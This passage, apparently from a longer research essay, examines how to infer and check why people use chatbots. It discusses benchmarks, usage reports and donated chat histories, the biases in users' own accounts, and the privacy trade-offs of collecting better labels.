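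A real user wouldn't have a complete list of goals to copy from, and one who hadn't decided what she wanted couldn't write one. But it would be much easier for the applicant to say that her paragraph was for a covering letter than to describe the final position of a set of blocks. The experiment shows that asking a question doesn't guarantee a correct inference, but it is weak evidence about how well questions would reveal real people's everyday purposes.

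*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) avoids the need for a human in another way. The benchmark starts with complete queries and makes them vague, so the missing details are known. Its filters kept 4,930 of about 100,000 queries and removed greetings, test messages and messages that depended on context, which are some of the hardest to label for purpose. Two annotators agreed well with a model about the details in the complete queries (kappas of 0.83 and 0.81), but all three took those details from the text. A model that recovers the missing details has therefore worked out what the user originally typed, which may not include her reason for typing it.

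Even if people answer honestly when asked about their purpose, the answers in ordinary transcripts won't represent all users, because a chatbot has most reason to ask when the answer would change its reply. A company that wanted representative answers would have to ask in a random sample of conversations. Asking after the reply would be better, because a pupil would then have less reason to pretend to be a teacher to get a full reply.

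### The time of day and linked surveys

Some evidence, such as the time of a conversation, can be collected without asking users anything. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic tracks Claude conversations by hour and day. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. People are 2.3 times as likely to ask for recipes at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for business correspondence peak slightly at 10 to 11 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

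These patterns are some evidence that the labels for work and personal use are meaningful. The classifier presumably isn't told which day it is, so random labels wouldn't change at weekends. But the pattern can't show how accurate the labels are. If the classifier is perfect, personal use really does rise from 35% on weekdays to about 50% at weekends. But if it finds 85% of personal conversations and wrongly labels 15% of the others as personal, a true rise from 29% to 50% would produce the same reported figures. The weekday estimate would then be six percentage points too high.

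Time can also help with a single message. Suppose a reader thinks that a letter sent on a weekday has an even chance of being personal. If weekends affect such letters as they affect conversations in general, the chance for the same letter on a Sunday would be:

odds = (0.50 / 0.50) / (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 1.86, or a chance of about 65%

The day of the week is a useful clue, but it would mislead a reader about a nurse on a Sunday shift or a teacher preparing for Monday. Anthropic also finds that the work people do at night and at weekends leans towards tasks from better-paid occupations, so a classifier that treated weekend messages as personal would make more mistakes about some jobs than others. If Anthropic gave its classifier the day of the week, it could no longer cite the weekend pattern as independent support for the labels.

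The same report includes a survey that Anthropic launched in April. Anthropic used a system designed to protect privacy to link the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude from mid-May to early June. It included up to 20 sessions per person and left out anyone with fewer than five. One finding was that people who handed more whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their future pay and job prospects.

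This correlation between people's answers and Claude's labels doesn't test whether the labels are right. To test them, Anthropic would have to ask people what those particular sessions were for. The closest comparison in the report concerns occupations. People estimated how much of their work AI could do, and their estimates were higher than Anthropic's measure of the tasks it had seen people do with Claude. But someone can believe that AI could draft her contracts without ever having asked it to, so the gap doesn't show how many uses the measure missed.

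The survey shows a weakness in inferring who users are from their tasks. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. The respondents aren't typical of all users, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing. Anyone who counted managers by the tasks in the transcripts would probably miss most of them.

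### Donated histories

Users can often download all their past conversations and give them to researchers. This practice, called data donation, lets independent researchers study chatbot use without the company's help. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Participants obtained their ChatGPT data under the European Union's data protection law and donated about 138,000 conversations. Each participant needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the sample excludes occasional users.

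Donated histories have an advantage over WildChat because most donors wrote their messages with no study in mind. A full history also helps identify purposes that extend over several chats. If the applicant asked about museum salaries on Monday and pasted in her paragraph on Tuesday, a reader could infer the purpose of the second chat from the first.

The donors in this study also told the researchers what they mainly used ChatGPT for, most often learning and education (71%), followed by daily life and decision support (67%). These statements described use in general, so they couldn't serve as correct answers for particular conversations. Karnam and colleagues used conversation topics to represent purpose and tested GPT-4o's labels against those of their own annotators. On 50 conversations, GPT-4o matched the annotators' final topic label 70% of the time.

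*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) comes closer to a test. Participants said which roles they used AI in and ranked them by frequency, and a model then labelled the chat histories that 52 of them had donated. Comparing each person's ranking with the ranking from the labels would show whether the classifier gets that person's overall pattern right. The classifier could still mislabel many individual chats even if the rankings matched.

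In *AI-Wrapped*, by Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026), 82 adults in the United States donated 48,495 conversations from 2025 and received a model's humorous summary of their year, with topics, habits and warnings. Some called it "accurate" and said they felt "seen". That is encouraging, but people often accept a personality sketch that would fit almost anyone, and the donors did not have to confirm what any specific conversation was for. The model also read only the users' messages, and only the first 400 characters of each, so it might have missed most of a pasted letter.

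A better test would repeat the search study by Verberne and colleagues with a random sample of each donor's recent conversations. A donor who has forgotten a chat from 2023 may only guess her purpose from the transcript, as any other annotator would. She might find "What did you do with the reply?" easier to answer than "What was your purpose?", but the researchers would need both answers if her plans had changed.

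It also helps to recruit more people instead of asking each one about more chats, because one person's conversations tend to be alike. If *m* is the number of conversations per person and *r* is how strongly errors cluster within a person, the sample is worth about:

total conversations / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.2, 6,000 conversations from 300 people are equivalent to about 1,250 independent ones, while 6,000 from 1,200 people are equivalent to about 3,330.

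Donors may also differ from people who refuse. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compares 425 people who agreed to donate more records with 342 who didn't. Both groups used ChatGPT about equally often, with medians of about one conversation every four days. But all of them already belonged to a group of ChatGPT donors, so the comparison can't show how that group differs from people who never donate. The two groups could also have used ChatGPT for different purposes, even though they used it about equally often.

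### Where people's own accounts go wrong

Users know things that no transcript contains, but they don't always report them. Karnam and colleagues cite evidence that people systematically under-report their AI use in surveys to make a good impression. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) collected 125 real cases of people hiding their LLM use and ran an experiment with 300 users. The type of task affected whether people intended to hide their use, mainly by changing how harshly they expected others to judge them.

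If people hide some purposes more than others, their answers will distort the test. Suppose 50 students wanted an essay to hand in and 50 wanted to learn, but 20 of the first group say they wanted to learn. A classifier that labelled all 100 correctly would disagree with those 20 answers and score 80%. A classifier that accepted the 20 false claims and labelled the other 80 students correctly would score 100%. Anonymous answers and neutrally worded questions might reduce this problem.

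People can also be sincere but wrong about their motives. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. The shoppers were wrong about what had caused their choice, but they could still have known that they wanted something to wear to a wedding. Similarly, the applicant may not know why she chose a chatbot over a friend who edits letters, or whether loneliness had something to do with it, but she knows that the paragraph is for a letter. Self-report is therefore more trustworthy about how people will immediately use a reply than about their motives for asking.

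Asking people about their use in general adds a further difficulty, because they have to summarise months of conversations. Among Karnam and colleagues' 300 donors, 45% named medical advice as a main use, while health accounted for 10.1% of their conversations. These figures are compatible, because the first counts people and the second counts conversations. Someone who asks about a frightening symptom twice a year may well consider medical advice one of her main uses.

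The same distinction may help explain the disagreement over therapy and companionship. These uses came first in Marc Zao-Sanders's ranking, but the nearest categories in the study by Chatterji and colleagues cover only about 2% of ChatGPT messages. Suppose 1,000 people have 50 conversations each, and 2% of these 50,000 conversations are for emotional support. Every person might have had one of those 1,000 conversations, or 20 people might have had all of them.

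The ranking is based on forum posts, and people choose what to post about, so it can't show which of these possibilities is right. It is good evidence that some people value this use highly, but not that this use is the most common.

But logs don't all give a figure near 2% either. In the donated histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, mental health made up 5.7% of conversations and role-play 6.4%. These donors were committed users, and the labels covered whole conversations and used different categories. In the study by Fang and colleagues, existential and emotional themes made up about a quarter of the topics in the summaries but appeared in the summaries of three-quarters of the participants. Counting people instead of topics triples the figure, even with the same data and model.

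### What better labels cost in privacy

More information about users would improve the labels, but much of it is more revealing than the labels. A company could learn that a paragraph was for a museum job by reading the applicant's email, but the email might also mention the illness of her father, who never agreed to take part. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of donated conversations, and information about family and friends was among the most common kinds.

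*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) warns that techniques for inferring personal information from chat histories could also serve surveillance, profiling or advertising. Its participants looked at inferences from their own ChatGPT histories and could describe their reactions without revealing the conversations. The researchers didn't collect the raw histories, although selected text went through OpenAI's systems.

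Researchers can protect donors in several ways, but each loses some evidence. BITE kept browsing records on the user's computer and asked for permission to share only the period between a conversation and a related email. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as approving individual addresses. Fang and colleagues let people delete conversations before sharing them, but some were still afraid of being judged. If people delete their most private chats, the remaining sample will understate how common private purposes are. Donors could perhaps give each deleted chat a broad label, so researchers could count it without seeing it.

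Complete anonymity prevents follow-up questions. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between students and their donated histories, so its researchers couldn't ask what a chat was for. They also couldn't delete a student's history if she changed her mind. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) had nine people use an AI companion and then answer an anonymous questionnaire, so its researchers couldn't match the answers to anyone's conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compromised in their study of four countries. They won't publish the text, even with names removed, but donors can still withdraw.

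Companies are also developing ways to analyse conversations without employees reading them, as Tamkin and colleagues did with Clio. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that uses a model inside protected hardware to answer questions such as "is the user frustrated?", and outsiders can inspect the software to confirm what it does with the data. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes a method that limits how much any one conversation can affect the published summary. Such methods typically add random noise to the results, which can obscure rare purposes because an error of 20 matters much more in a count of 30 than in a count of 10,000.

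These systems protect people while a model labels their conversations. They don't make the labels correct, but they could make testing them less intrusive. The test needs only a table of how often each user answer coincides with each classifier label. A company could ask a few thousand volunteers about recent conversations, use a protected system to match their answers to the labels, and publish the counts. Anthropic's survey shows that linking answers to usage on this scale is feasible. Volunteers also wouldn't have to explain themselves fully; the applicant, for example, could tick "job application" without mentioning her father.
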